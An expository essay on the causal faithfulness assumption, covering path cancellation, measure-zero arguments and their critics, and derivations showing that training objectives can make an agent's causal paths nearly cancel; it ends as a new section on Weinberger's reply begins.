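# Does optimization make trained agents violate causal faithfulness?

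## Causal graphs and the faithfulness condition

Causal faithfulness is an assumption researchers use to infer causes from statistical data. It says that variables with an open causal connection are statistically dependent, so if the data show no dependence, there is no such connection. The assumption can fail when a cause acts on an effect along two routes whose influences cancel exactly, because the data then look as if the cause did nothing. The usual view is that such cancellation would be a fluke, since almost any change in the strength of either route destroys it. That view is easiest to hold about systems whose parameters nobody chose. Training adjusts an AI agent's parameters step by step to score well on some objective, and it is less obvious that this process avoids exact cancellation.

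### Equations and graphs

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes, plus a noise term for causes the model leaves out. Unlike an ordinary equation, it has a direction, so changing an effect directly does not change its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and whether the meat cooks depends on the flame. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it with a match overrides the equation for the flame. This cooks the meat but does not change the igniter. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

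The running example has three variables and two equations:

M = aX + noise

Y = bX + cM + noise

X and each noise term have variance 1, and the noise terms are independent of X and of each other. The coefficients a, b and c are the strengths of the three influences. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives a medical example from Hesslow with roughly this structure. A birth-control pill (X) may cause thrombosis (Y) directly, but it also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy (M), which itself encourages thrombosis.

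The equations can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are X→M, M→Y and X→Y. If following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The graph shows which variables enter each equation, but not how strongly or in what form. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are included. If M is left out, only X→Y remains, and that arrow represents both the original direct effect and the effect through pregnancy.

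### From the graph to the data

The causal Markov condition connects a graph to probabilities. Under this condition, a variable is independent of every other variable except its own direct and indirect effects, given the values of its direct causes. The condition follows mathematically when the noise terms are independent of one another, but it can fail if the model omits a common cause.

Working out everything that the Markov condition implies for a large graph takes a further rule, d-separation. To apply it, one takes each path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether the path is open or blocked. The answer depends on which variables one conditions on, that is, holds constant by comparing only cases that share the same value. An intermediate variable B can sit on a path in three ways:

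- In a chain, A→B→C, the path is open until one conditions on B. Exposure to chickenpox at a daycare centre predicts a rash, but among children who already have the infection, exposure predicts nothing more.
- In a fork, A←B→C, the path is again open until one conditions on B. In a mixed pile of lead and copper pennies, density and electrical conductivity are correlated, because the metal determines both. Within each metal the correlation disappears.
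- In a collider, A→B←C, the path is blocked until one conditions on B or on one of B's effects. A flat battery and an empty tank are independent faults, but if a car will not start and the battery turns out to be fine, an empty tank becomes more likely.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give the illustrations in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* and credit the last one to Pearl. They compare a path to a pipe with a valve at every variable. Conditioning on a variable opens its valve if it was closed and closes it if it was open, and a single closed valve blocks the path. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked.

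The Markov condition guarantees that d-separated variables are independent. It offers nothing in the other direction, and on its own it never implies that any two variables are dependent. Faithfulness supplies the missing half: a distribution is faithful to a graph if it contains no conditional independence beyond those that the graph entails. With both conditions in force, variables are independent exactly when they are d-separated, and an analyst can reason backwards from data to graph. ("Faithful reasoning" in language models is a different idea: in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), for example, it means that a model's action really comes about through the reasoning it writes out.)

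*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes faithfulness as the typical foundation of both methods that test for independence and traditional methods that score candidate graphs. The PC algorithm, the best-known method that tests for independence, removes the edge between two variables if it finds them independent, with or without conditioning on others, and then orients as many of the remaining edges as it can. The chain X→M→Y, its reverse X←M←Y and the fork X←M→Y all entail a single independence, between X and Y given M, so the algorithm cannot tell them apart. It can distinguish the collider X→M←Y from these three because X and Y are independent there but become dependent given M.

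### The triangle when its two paths cancel

Substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives

Y = (b + ac)X + c × (noise in M) + (noise in Y)

Because X has variance 1 and is independent of both noise terms, cov(X, Y) = b + ac, where b comes from the direct arrow and ac is the product of the coefficients along the route through M. When b = −ac, the covariance is zero. X also drops out when Y is written in terms of X and the noise terms, so Y is independent of X, not merely uncorrelated with it. X still causes Y along both routes, but the two effects cancel, which is called path cancellation. Because an arrow joins X and Y, no choice of conditioning variables d-separates them. The graph therefore does not imply this independence, and the distribution is not faithful to the graph that produced it.

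If a = 0.5, c = 0.8 and b = −0.4, X and Y are independent, but among cases with the same M their correlation is about −0.34, because conditioning on M blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct one. X and M are dependent, as are M and Y, so the pattern is the one a collider at M would produce. The PC algorithm would therefore drop the edge between X and Y and return X→M←Y, a graph in which X has no influence on Y and Y causes M. More data would not correct the mistake, because the collider graph is faithful to the distribution. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, calls such failures undetectable, a term he takes from Zhang and Spirtes.

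The label assumes that the analyst does not know the order of the variables. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) point out in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* that an analyst who knows X comes before M and M before Y can avoid the difficulty by testing X against Y given M, where a nonzero result establishes the direct arrow. The order is often obvious for an AI agent, since inputs precede outputs, but an analyst who records only X and Y cannot run the test. Uhler and colleagues also show that the triangle allows cancellations other than b = −ac. If a = bc, for instance, X and M look independent given Y, although X causes M.

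### Total and direct effects

In the triangle, "the effect of X" can mean two different quantities. The total effect is the change in Y per unit change in X when an experimenter sets X and lets M respond. It equals b + ac, which is zero when the two paths cancel. The direct effect is the change in Y per unit change in X when the experimenter sets X and holds M fixed. It equals b, or −0.4 with the numbers above. A flawless randomised trial of X that measured only Y would therefore show no effect, while the same trial with M held fixed would show a substantial one.

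Whether the direct or the total effect matters depends on the question. Pearl cares about the pill's direct effect because it reflects a stable biological relationship, whereas the total effect shifts with marital status and anything else that affects a woman's chance of becoming pregnant. A cancellation is fragile for the same reason. It holds for one value of a, so X and Y are dependent again in a population where a is different.

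In a linear model, the direct effect is b whatever level M is held at. In non-linear models, which include most trained agents, the direct effect can depend on that level. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only if he receives a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only if he has taken aspirin. The drug has no direct effect when his aspirin intake is held at zero, its untreated level, but it does have one when the intake is held at a suitable positive dose. A claim that a variable has no direct effect on an agent's behaviour therefore has to specify the levels at which the intermediate variables were held.

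Confounding can also cancel an effect, even when there is only one causal route from cause to effect. Spirtes and colleagues discuss an invented table of 52 patients that Simpson published in 1951. Among the men, 62% of the treated and 57% of the untreated survive; among the women, 44% and 40% do. Overall, exactly half of the treated and half of the untreated survive. The women are more likely to receive the treatment and more likely to die, so the fork through sex, a common cause of treatment and survival, offsets the drug's benefit. The total effect is nonzero, and a randomised trial would reveal it by breaking the link between sex and treatment. Independence in observational data therefore doesn't establish whether the total effect is zero.

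### How much data a weak dependence needs

Exact balance is the extreme case. With a finite sample, a dependence too weak to detect misleads an analyst just as badly as one that is absent, and such a dependence is a near-violation of faithfulness. To detect a correlation ρ with 80% power (a four-in-five chance of finding it) at the 5% significance level takes about

n ≈ 7.85/ρ²

observations. Gotts, Gilmore and Martin (2024), in *Harnessing slow event-related fMRI...*, give the formula in this form, except that they first apply Fisher's transformation to the correlation, which hardly alters small values. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the normal cut-off for a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 the one for 80% power. A correlation of 0.1 calls for about 785 observations and a correlation of 0.01 for about 78,500.

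Suppose that b in the triangle is −0.39 instead of −0.4. The two routes no longer cancel, so strictly speaking faithfulness holds. But the correlation between X and Y is 0.0078, and detecting it would take roughly 129,000 observations, compared with about 70 to detect the direct effect by conditioning on M. For this reason statisticians also study a stricter condition, λ-strong-faithfulness, under which every partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero must exceed some threshold λ in absolute value.

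### Where a trained agent enters the graph

An agent can be represented in a causal graph as a single node. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) starts with a graph in which the agent's decision has parents, the variables it observes, but no equation. A policy, which is a rule that maps observations to decisions, supplies the missing equation and turns the graph into an ordinary structural model. One of the paper's examples is a system that predicts applicants' grades for a university. Race influences which high school an applicant attends, and the system observes the school. Suppose it also observed race. With X for race, M for the quality of the school and Y for the prediction, this is the triangle again, but now a describes the population, while training sets b and c. If b = −ac, the predictions would be uncorrelated with race even though the system responds to both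 race and school quality.

The alternative is to treat the agent's internal computation as the causal graph, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) do for a language model in *The Hydra Effect*. The input text serves as the outside conditions, the activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) are the variables, and overwriting an activation is an intervention. Total and direct effects are defined as before. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses two kinds of component as nodes: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process each position separately. Each head has an edge to every later node, because all the components add their outputs to a shared running sum. Two heads in successive layers therefore form a triangle with any later component, and a large model contains a vast number of routes whose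 effects could in principle cancel.

On either description, training sets the coefficients. The standard defence of faithfulness is that coefficients set by chance would almost never satisfy an equality such as b = −ac, because its solutions have zero volume in the space of possible coefficients. Training instead moves the coefficients towards values that lower a loss, so the question is whether, and under which objectives, it systematically produces b = −ac.

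## The measure-zero argument and its assumption about probability

Spirtes and colleagues describe faithfulness as the "normal" relation between a causal graph and the probabilities it generates, and they proved the zero-volume result for linear models. The critics of faithfulness discussed below accept the theorem but dispute the step from zero volume to zero probability, which depends on where the parameters come from.

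### The proof for linear models

The theorem covers linear models like the triangle, with normally distributed noise. The triangle has six parameters, one for each arrow and one for the variance of each noise term, so each possible version of it is a point in a six-dimensional space. The theorem requires every noise variance to be positive, which still allows cancellation. *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition* (Steel, 2006) explains that this requirement excludes two simpler ways for faithfulness to fail. A variable that never varies is independent of everything, and a variable that is an exact function of its cause adds no information once the cause is known.

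The proof begins by turning each independence into an equation. For jointly normal variables, independence given some set of other variables is equivalent to a partial correlation of zero. When the noise variances are all 1, the covariance of two variables is a sum of products of coefficients, with one product for each route that runs backwards along arrows from the first variable to some variable and then forwards along arrows to the second (either part may be empty). Partial correlations are fractions whose numerators are sums of products of covariances. Each independence is therefore equivalent to some polynomial in the parameters being zero.

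Uhler and colleagues work out all six polynomials for the triangle with noise variances of 1:

| Pair | Held constant | Independent when this is zero |
|---|---|---|
| X and M | nothing | a |
| X and Y | nothing | b + ac |
| M and Y | nothing | c + ab + a²c |
| X and M | Y | a − bc |
| X and Y | M | b |
| M and Y | X | c |

The third row has one term for each route from M to Y: along the direct arrow (c), back to X and then along the arrow from X to Y (ab), and back to X and then forwards through M again (a²c). It equals zero when confounding by X exactly cancels M's effect on Y, much as sex hid the drug's benefit in Simpson's table. For example, a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0.5 give 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. The fourth row equals zero when the direct influence of X on M cancels the dependence created by conditioning on their common effect Y. The three rows with a single coefficient equal zero only when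 an arrow has no strength.

The next step is to check that none of these polynomials is zero everywhere. If the graph entails an independence, the corresponding polynomial is zero for all parameter values, but that independence does not violate faithfulness. If the graph does not entail the independence, it is enough to find one set of parameter values that makes the two variables dependent. For b + ac, setting b = 1 and the other coefficients to 0 gives 1.

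Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, the set where it is zero has no volume. For b + ac, varying b while holding a and c fixed traces a line through parameter space that meets the cancelling surface at one point, b = −ac. A point has no length, and adding up zero lengths over all values of a and c gives zero volume. More complicated polynomials can have several roots along a line, but never more than their degree, unless they are zero on the whole line. That happens only where all the coefficients, which are polynomials in the remaining parameters, are zero, so the same argument with one parameter fewer shows that these lines add no volume either.

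Finally, the number of equations is finite. With p variables there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, and for each pair there are 2^(p−2) choices of which other variables to hold constant. That makes 6 equations for three variables and 11,520 for ten. A finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume, so the unfaithful parameter values have measure zero.

### Discrete variables and more general models

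Christopher Meek extended the theorem to discrete variables in 1995. The parameters of a discrete model are the entries in its tables of conditional probabilities. If X, M and Y in the triangle can each be only 0 or 1, there are seven of them: one for X, two for M (one for each value of X) and four for Y (one for each combination of X and M). Write m₀ and m₁ for the probability that M = 1 when X is 0 or 1, and write y₀₁, for example, for the probability that Y = 1 when X = 0 and M = 1. Then X and Y are independent when

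m₁y₁₁ + (1 − m₁)y₁₀ = m₀y₀₁ + (1 − m₀)y₀₀

This is again a polynomial equation, so the volume argument carries over. The harder part is showing that the polynomials are not identically zero. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2026) point out in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful* that Meek's original proof relied on a property that binary distributions do not always have. Meek gave a correct proof in 1998.

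Boeken and colleagues also prove a version that covers many other families of models. It requires the probability densities to be analytic functions of the parameters, which means that near any point a power series reproduces them exactly. Like a polynomial, an analytic function on a connected region is zero either everywhere or only on a set without volume. If the family also contains at least one faithful model, the unfaithful parameters have measure zero.

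Neural networks do not always satisfy the analyticity requirement. A rectified linear unit, a common component, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example in the data, it always outputs zero on that data, and small changes to the weights do not alter this. Any independence this produces therefore holds over a region of parameter space with positive volume. Such an independence is less misleading than one caused by cancellation, though, because the unit transmits nothing within the range of the data.

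### Why "open and dense" is not a probability

These theorems all assume a finite list of parameters. If each variable may depend on its causes in any way, the space of models has infinitely many dimensions and no standard notion of volume. For this case, Boeken and colleagues prove a topological result, which depends on how close models are to one another. For each variable, they find the largest difference between the probabilities that two models on the same graph give to the same event, given the same values of the variable's direct causes. The distance between the models is the sum of these differences.

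With this distance, the set of faithful models is open and dense. "Open" means that all models close enough to a faithful model are also faithful. "Dense" means that every unfaithful model has faithful models arbitrarily close to it. In the triangle, if b + ac is nonzero, it stays nonzero under any small enough change in the coefficients. If it is zero, an arbitrarily small change in b makes it nonzero.

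Boeken and colleagues prove density by using polynomials in a new way. They blend each mechanism of an unfaithful model with the matching mechanism from a faithful one, giving the faithful one weight λ. A given dependence is present in the blend whenever a certain polynomial in λ is nonzero. Since the polynomial is nonzero at λ = 1, it has finitely many roots, so the dependence is present for all sufficiently small positive λ. As λ shrinks to zero, the blend approaches the original model.

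A set can be open and dense without containing almost all points. Density alone allows a set to have zero total length, as the rational numbers do on the number line. Requiring the set to be open as well still allows it to leave out much of the space, as Boeken and colleagues show with a classic example, the Smith–Volterra–Cantor set. Take the interval from 0 to 1 and remove a piece of length 1/4 from the middle. Then remove a piece of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining parts, 1/64 from the middle of each of the next four, and so on. The removed pieces form an open set, which is dense because every stretch of the interval, however short, overlaps a removed piece. Their total length is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1/2, so a point chosen uniformly at random from the interval has a probability of 1/2 of falling outside the set.

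The topological theorem therefore doesn't give the probability that a model is faithful. It would hold even if a procedure produced an unfaithful model every time. It does imply that every unfaithful model has faithful models arbitrarily close to it.

### The missing premise

The measure-zero theorem is closer to a claim about probability, but it still isn't one. Weinberger compares the situation to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board with a line drawn on it. The line has no area. Whether the dart can hit it depends on the throw, which the board's geometry doesn't determine. Fairly weak assumptions about the throw make the probability of a hit zero, but some assumption is necessary.

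The original argument assumes that any set of parameter values with zero volume has zero probability, an assumption Steel identifies and calls L. According to Steel, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines use L without giving a reason to believe it. L cannot be true in general. The pairs of equal values form a diagonal line in the plane, and a line has zero area, so L would make us certain, before looking, that no two quantities are ever equal.

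It is unclear what a probability for a parameter means. Weinberger observes that a causal model's parameters are constant within any one population, so data from that population contain no variation in them. Steel suggests thinking of a physical chance process that gives different populations different parameters. For trained agents, this process is training, which usually starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, so each run yields different final parameters. The probability of a cancellation is then the share of runs that end in one.

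L holds if the parameters have a joint density, a function whose integral over a region gives the region's probability, because the integral over a region without volume is zero. Informally, Steel's condition is that each parameter varies continuously, both by itself and given the values of any of the others.

The second half of the condition is harder to meet. Suppose a and c are drawn from normal distributions, and a designer then sets b to −ac. Each of the three coefficients has a continuous distribution on its own. But a and c together determine b, so every draw lies on the surface b = −ac, where the effects cancel. X and Y are therefore independent with probability one, even though that surface has zero volume.

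Steel compares this condition with an earlier proposal by Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, that parameters should "vary independently". Steel takes this to mean that the values of some parameters never restrict the range of another, and shows that it doesn't guarantee a joint density. If one parameter is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability and another is uniform between 0 and 1, neither restricts the other's range, but they have no joint density because all the probability lies on two lines. Independent variation is also not necessary, since two parameters can restrict each other's ranges and still have a joint density, as when they are spread evenly over a triangle.

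L is stronger than a defence of faithfulness needs. If a is fixed at 0.5 in every training run, all the probability lies on a plane, so L is false. But if b varies continuously given c, the chance that b equals exactly −0.5c is still zero. The defence needs only a zero probability that the parameters land on a surface where an extra independence appears. A training process can undermine the defence by tying together just the few coefficients that enter one cancellation.

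Random initialisation does not guarantee that a trained network is faithful. Initial weights typically come from normal or uniform distributions, which have densities, so a linear network is almost surely faithful before training. But the measure-zero argument requires a suitable distribution over the weights after training. Training maps initial weights to final ones, and if it sends many starting points to the same surface, the final weights may not have a density.

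### Parameters that cluster around balanced values

The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover object to the premise, arguing that policymakers deliberately adjust parameters so that unwanted effects cancel. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, makes a related argument about evolution, which can balance parameters without anyone intending it. Organisms need to hold many internal quantities steady, and those with badly balanced mechanisms tend to die before they reproduce. Even if all parameter values had once been equally common, balanced ones would now be greatly overrepresented among the survivors.

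Andersen's main example is the sea slug, some species of which live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely with the tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in the slug's muscle cells together keep the overall ion concentration stable. External salinity affects the cells in several ways, but Andersen argues that internal and external salinity are statistically independent over the range the slugs normally encounter. A biologist who already knew that salt matters to slugs would see this independence and look for a regulating mechanism, while one who had only the data would conclude that the two were unconnected.

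The measure-zero argument works for any probability density over the parameters, including one with a sharp peak at the balanced values. Andersen is therefore not quite right that the argument's error is to assume that all parameter values are equally probable. Suppose that selection makes b equal to −ac plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.001. Then b is almost certain to be very close to the cancelling value, −ac, but the probability that it equals −ac exactly is still zero. Steel makes the same point about complex biological and social systems, where so many factors affect each parameter that some continuous variation almost always remains.

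But this reply defends only the literal claim. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.8, an error of 0.001 in b produces a near-violation that would take about 13 million observations to detect. Andersen argues that apparent violations matter as much as genuine ones, because an investigator who doesn't yet know the graph cannot tell them apart. Here the objection succeeds without any claim about equal weighting.

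Andersen also offers an analogy that is stronger than the clustering argument. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people come across them constantly because they do not pick numbers at random from the number line. The distribution of the numbers they use has no density, since individual rational numbers have positive probability. Exact violations of faithfulness would be common if the process that sets the parameters worked the same way. It would if it computed one coefficient from the others, but clustering around a balance is not enough to establish this.

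How tightly the parameters cluster depends on disturbances as well as on selection. Steel argues that selection for balance makes near-violations probable only if little else disturbs the parameters. That condition usually fails in wild populations and societies, but it is closer to true of laboratory animals. In some gene knockout experiments, disabling one gene causes a second to produce more of a protein with a similar function. Because the animals are highly inbred and raised under standard conditions, this compensation can be much the same in all of them, and disabling the gene may appear to have no effect. Trained networks are arguably closer to the laboratory case, since their parameters stay fixed after training unless someone updates them.

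Independent variation in the parameters doesn't guarantee that near-violations are rare, either. Weinberger gives the example of two coins that each land heads 90% of the time. Neither coin affects the other, but both will land heads 81% of the time. Similarly, if a is always close to 0.5, c close to 0.8 and b close to −0.4, the two paths will nearly cancel every time, even if the three coefficients vary independently. Weinberger calls such a cancellation coincidental, and criticises Pearl for inferring from independent variation that cancellations are rare.

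### What the argument proves without the premise

Without L, the theorem still shows that every graph has faithful parameter values, so d-separation finds all the independences that hold for every choice of parameters. Any other independence depends on particular values. An analyst who finds one in a system known to be connected can therefore conclude that the parameters satisfy some equation, and can ask why they do.

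The theorem also shows that exact cancellations are fragile. Suppose someone adds small, independent, normally distributed noise to every coefficient of a trained linear model. Because the noise has a density and is independent of the original coefficients, the new coefficients also have a density, however training chose the originals. The altered model is therefore faithful with probability one, although the dependence this creates may be too weak to detect if the noise is small. An exact cancellation can last only while something holds the parameters in place or readjusts them when they vary.

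The theorem alone gives no estimate of how often cancellations occur in trained agents. For cases where so little is known about the parameters, Weinberger defends faithfulness without relying on probability. A graph with no connection between X and Y predicts that they are independent whatever the coefficients are. A graph with two cancelling paths fits the independence only if we also assume that b = −ac, and it doesn't explain why that equality holds. Weinberger treats this as a reason to prefer the first graph, though other evidence can override it. The reason is much weaker when an analyst knows that training rewarded the independence, because the training then explains the equality.

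## How minimising a loss produces cancelling causal paths

Training can explain an equality such as b = −ac if the objective favours an outcome that stays constant as X varies. Cartwright and Hoover raised this possibility for human planners, but the same reasoning applies to any process that adjusts parameters to reduce a loss. How nearly exact the cancellation is depends on the penalty for compensating and the information available to the optimizer.

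### The policymaker objection

In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright argues that cancellations are common in social systems and engineered devices because people offset side effects they dislike, "either by following an explicit plan or by less systematic fiddling". Hoover makes the same point about macroeconomic policy, which succeeds when it brings about the supposedly negligible case of cancellation. Both object to assuming faithfulness where some process selects for balance, though neither rejects it everywhere.

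Steel illustrates the objection with a city that widens and resurfaces its roads. Better roads are safer, which reduces traffic deaths, but they also encourage speeding, which increases them. At first, the speeding causes more deaths than the safer roads prevent. The city then hires more police and raises fines, which weakens the link between better roads and speeding. Because money is short, it does just enough to stop the road programme from adding to deaths.

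Suppose the direct effect of better roads on deaths is −0.4, the effect of speeding on deaths is 0.8, and the effect of better roads on speeding is 0.75. The total effect of better roads on deaths is then −0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2. If extra policing reduces the effect of better roads on speeding from 0.75 to 0.5, the total effect is zero, and a statistician who compares improved and unimproved districts finds no relation between better roads and deaths.

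*Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy* (Goldfeld and Blinder, 1972) describes an earlier version of this problem in economics. A government forecasts shocks to national income and sets its spending to offset them. An economist then estimates the effect of spending by regressing income on it. The better the government's forecasts, the weaker the effect appears. If the central bank's own forecasts are useless, the estimate is 75% of the true effect when the government's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the shocks, about a tenth when the correlation is 0.95, and exactly zero when the forecasts are perfect.

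Washington Monthly describes the same effect in a car. A driver presses the accelerator harder uphill and eases off downhill. If the driver compensates correctly, speed is uncorrelated with both the hills and the pedal position, so neither appears to affect it.

### The best response when action has a price

In these examples, the compensation is assumed to succeed. A small model shows how much compensation an optimizer would choose. The derivations from here to the discussion of Weinberger's reply are original except where a source is cited.

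An agent observes X, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and takes an action A that affects the outcome Y:

A = −kX + noise

Y = bX + A + noise

This is the triangle again, with A in place of M. The arrow from X to A has strength −k and the arrow from A to Y has strength 1, so the total effect of X on Y is b − k. Training chooses k to minimise

E[Y²] + cE[A²]

where E stands for an average over cases. The first term penalises any departure of the outcome from zero. The second charges for acting, and c is now the price of action rather than the strength of an arrow.

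Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (b − k)X plus noise. The loss is therefore

(b − k)² + ck² + terms that do not contain k

Its slope with respect to k is −2(b − k) + 2ck, which is zero when

k = b/(1 + c)

At that value the total effect of X on Y is

b − k = bc/(1 + c)

The remainder is zero only if action carries no penalty or X had no direct effect to begin with. If an agent at full cancellation reduces k by a small amount δ, the first term of the loss rises by only δ², while the second falls by about 2cbδ (taking b to be positive). For small enough δ the fall is larger than the rise, so if action is penalised at all, minimising the loss leaves some of the effect in place.

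The table gives the results for b = 1 when the total noise in Y from both sources has variance 1. The last column uses the earlier formula for 80% power at the 5% level.

| Price of action, c | Share of X's effect offset | Correlation left between X and Y | Observations needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.45 | about 40 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.091 | about 960 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.0099 | about 80,000 |
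| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.0010 | about 7.9 million |

Once c is small, cutting it by a factor of ten multiplies the required sample size by about a hundred, but the direct effect stays large. At c = 0.01, if half of the noise enters through the action, an analyst who also records A needs only about 20 observations to detect the direct effect by holding A constant. Without noise in the action, A would be an exact function of X, and the analyst could not vary one while holding the other fixed.

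In this model, an optimizer can coordinate the parameters perfectly without violating faithfulness. Suppose training produces agents for many environments, each with its own b. Every pair (b, k) then lies on the line k = b/(1 + c), which has no area, so Steel's assumption L is false. But when c is positive, this line meets the line of exact cancellation, k = b, only at b = 0, so X and Y remain dependent for every other value of b.

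Steel's city looks for the cheapest policy under which better roads cause no extra deaths, whereas this agent trades the leftover effect against the cost of acting at a fixed rate. In the model, the city minimises k² subject to b − k ≤ 0, and for positive b the solution is exactly k = b, however expensive action is. This hard requirement is the limiting case in which the penalty for a leftover effect becomes infinitely large compared with the cost of acting. If the city instead tolerates a leftover effect of up to 0.01, the cheapest policy leaves exactly 0.01.

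### Uncertain effects and imperfect observation

Even when an action carries no penalty, it may not be worth taking in full. In *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) discuss William Brainard's attenuation principle, which says that a policymaker who is unsure what a policy will do should react less than one who is certain. They consider this wise in general but argue that it can make a central bank too cautious.

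The principle has a simple form in the model. Suppose each unit of action changes Y by g units, where g has mean 1 and variance τ² and varies independently of everything else. A stronger response now adds uncertainty of its own, and the average of Y² contains an extra term τ²k². This has the same form as the cost of action, so the best response becomes

k = b/(1 + c + τ²)

The rule that Goldfeld and Blinder take from Brainard also has the variance of the policy's effect in the denominator. If the standard deviation of g is 0.1, its variance is 0.01, which affects k as much as an action cost of 0.01 would.

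If g varies from case to case, X also affects the variance of Y. The agent's response grows as X moves away from zero, and the error it introduces grows in proportion, so Y varies more. X and Y are therefore dependent even if their correlation is zero. Comparing the variance of Y at different values of X could reveal this dependence.

An agent may also see X imperfectly. Suppose it responds to a reading equal to X plus independent error of variance w, and suppose acting carries no penalty and has a known effect. The best response to the reading is k = b/(1 + w). If r is the correlation between the reading and X, then r² = 1/(1 + w), and the total effect of X on Y is b(1 − r²). At r = 0.95, about 10% of the effect remains. With b = 1 and the same unit noise as before, detecting this remaining effect takes about 900 observations.

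The reading's covariance with Y, by contrast, is b − k(1 + w), which is exactly zero at the optimum. If all the variables are normally distributed, the outcome is therefore independent of the reading, although it still depends on X, the quantity the agent is trying to measure. The same applies to Washington Monthly's driver, because the fluctuations in speed that a good driver leaves are uncorrelated with anything visible from the car. An analyst who records only the agent's inputs would miss the remaining dependence on X, but one with a separate, more accurate measurement of X might detect it.

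### Learning the response from a finite sample

So far we have treated b as known, but in practice it has to be estimated from data. Suppose action carries no penalty, all the noise enters through the outcome with variance 1, and b is estimated by least squares from m training cases. The estimate's error has a standard deviation of about 1/√m. Since the agent sets k equal to the estimate, the remaining total effect is typically about 1/√m, and so is the correlation between X and Y once the agent is in use.

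Putting ρ = 1/√m into the sample-size formula gives

n ≈ 7.85m

An observer therefore needs roughly eight times as many cases as the agent trained on. An agent trained on 10,000 cases typically leaves a correlation of about 0.01, which takes about 78,500 observations to detect.

This figure assumes a leftover correlation of exactly 1/√m, but about two thirds of training runs leave a smaller one. Averaged over runs, an observer with eight times the training sample detects the dependence only about half the time, and would need about 59 times the training sample to detect it 80% of the time. An observer with a sample the same size as the agent's would detect it in about 17% of runs, compared with a false alarm rate of 5% if there were no dependence.

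When the loss penalises action, both the penalty and estimation error contribute to the leftover effect. More training data makes k more precise, but k converges on b/(1 + c) rather than b. With b = 1 and c = 0.01, the two contributions are about equal at m = 10,000. At larger m, most of the leftover effect remains because removing it would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the rest of the loss.

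Training usually approaches the optimum in steps. Gradient descent, for example, repeatedly moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the model with free action and known b, a step size of 0.1 multiplies the gap b − k by 0.8 each time. An agent that starts with k = 0 and b = 1 has a gap of about 0.012 after 20 steps and about 0.000014 after 50. Different starting values lead to different final values, so if the initial k has a density, the final k has one too. In this model at least, finite training brings the starting points very close to the cancelling value without collapsing them onto it.

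These results suggest that near-violations are more likely than exact ones. In the model, paths cancel exactly only if the loss does not penalise action (or there is a hard requirement on the outcome), the agent has full information about the effects, and training reaches the optimum. If any of these conditions fails, a dependence remains, but it may be too weak to detect.

After training, the disturbances that Steel describes can also break a cancellation by changing the policy's surroundings, even if the policy itself stays fixed. If k = b = 1 and the effect of X then rises by 1%, the new total effect is 0.01, about as large as the one left by an action cost of 0.01. Steel adds that disturbances need not average out. If the influences on speeding mostly increase it, better roads will tend to cause extra deaths again, even if the city initially balanced the two effects.

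### Objectives that do not select a cancellation

The loss E[Y²] favours cancellation because it penalises variation in the outcome, including variation due to X. Many objectives don't penalise this variation. For example, suppose the agent maximises E[Y] − cE[A²]. An extra unit of action raises Y by one unit whatever X is, so the best action is the constant 1/(2c). The agent therefore ignores X, and the total effect stays at b.

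*Causality and Robust Optimization* (Yabe, 2020) describes an intermediate case, in which a shopkeeper raises the price of umbrellas when it rains. Rain increases demand, and the higher price offsets part of that increase. If demand is d + bX − gP, where X is rain, P is the price and g is the number of sales lost per unit increase in price, then revenue, P times demand, is highest at P = (d + bX)/(2g). Demand at that price is (d + bX)/2, so the price offsets half of the effect of rain. A shopkeeper who wanted to sell the same number of umbrellas every day would offset all of it. The causal graph is the same for both shopkeepers, and the objective alone determines whether the paths cancel.

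Plain prediction doesn't favour creating cancellation in the agent's output either, though it reproduces any cancellation that already exists in the population. Suppose a linear model predicts a target from several inputs by minimising the average squared error. At the optimum, the error is uncorrelated with every input, because otherwise the model could use that input to improve the prediction. The prediction therefore has the same covariance with each input as the target does. In the earlier system that predicts students' grades from race and school quality, the predictions are uncorrelated with race only if the actual grades are.

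The prediction error is different, because an input affects it both through the target and through the prediction, and least squares makes these two effects cancel. In terms of the earlier model, the prediction is a free action and the error is the outcome that the loss holds steady. Finding that a model's errors are unrelated to an input therefore does not show that the model ignores it. For any objective, it is useful to ask which variable, if any, it rewards keeping constant.

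### Weinberger's reply: put the optimizer in the graph

Weinberger accepts that policymakers can make paths cancel but denies that the standard examples are counterexamples to faithfulness. In his view, the examples omit variables that the analyst should have included for other reasons.

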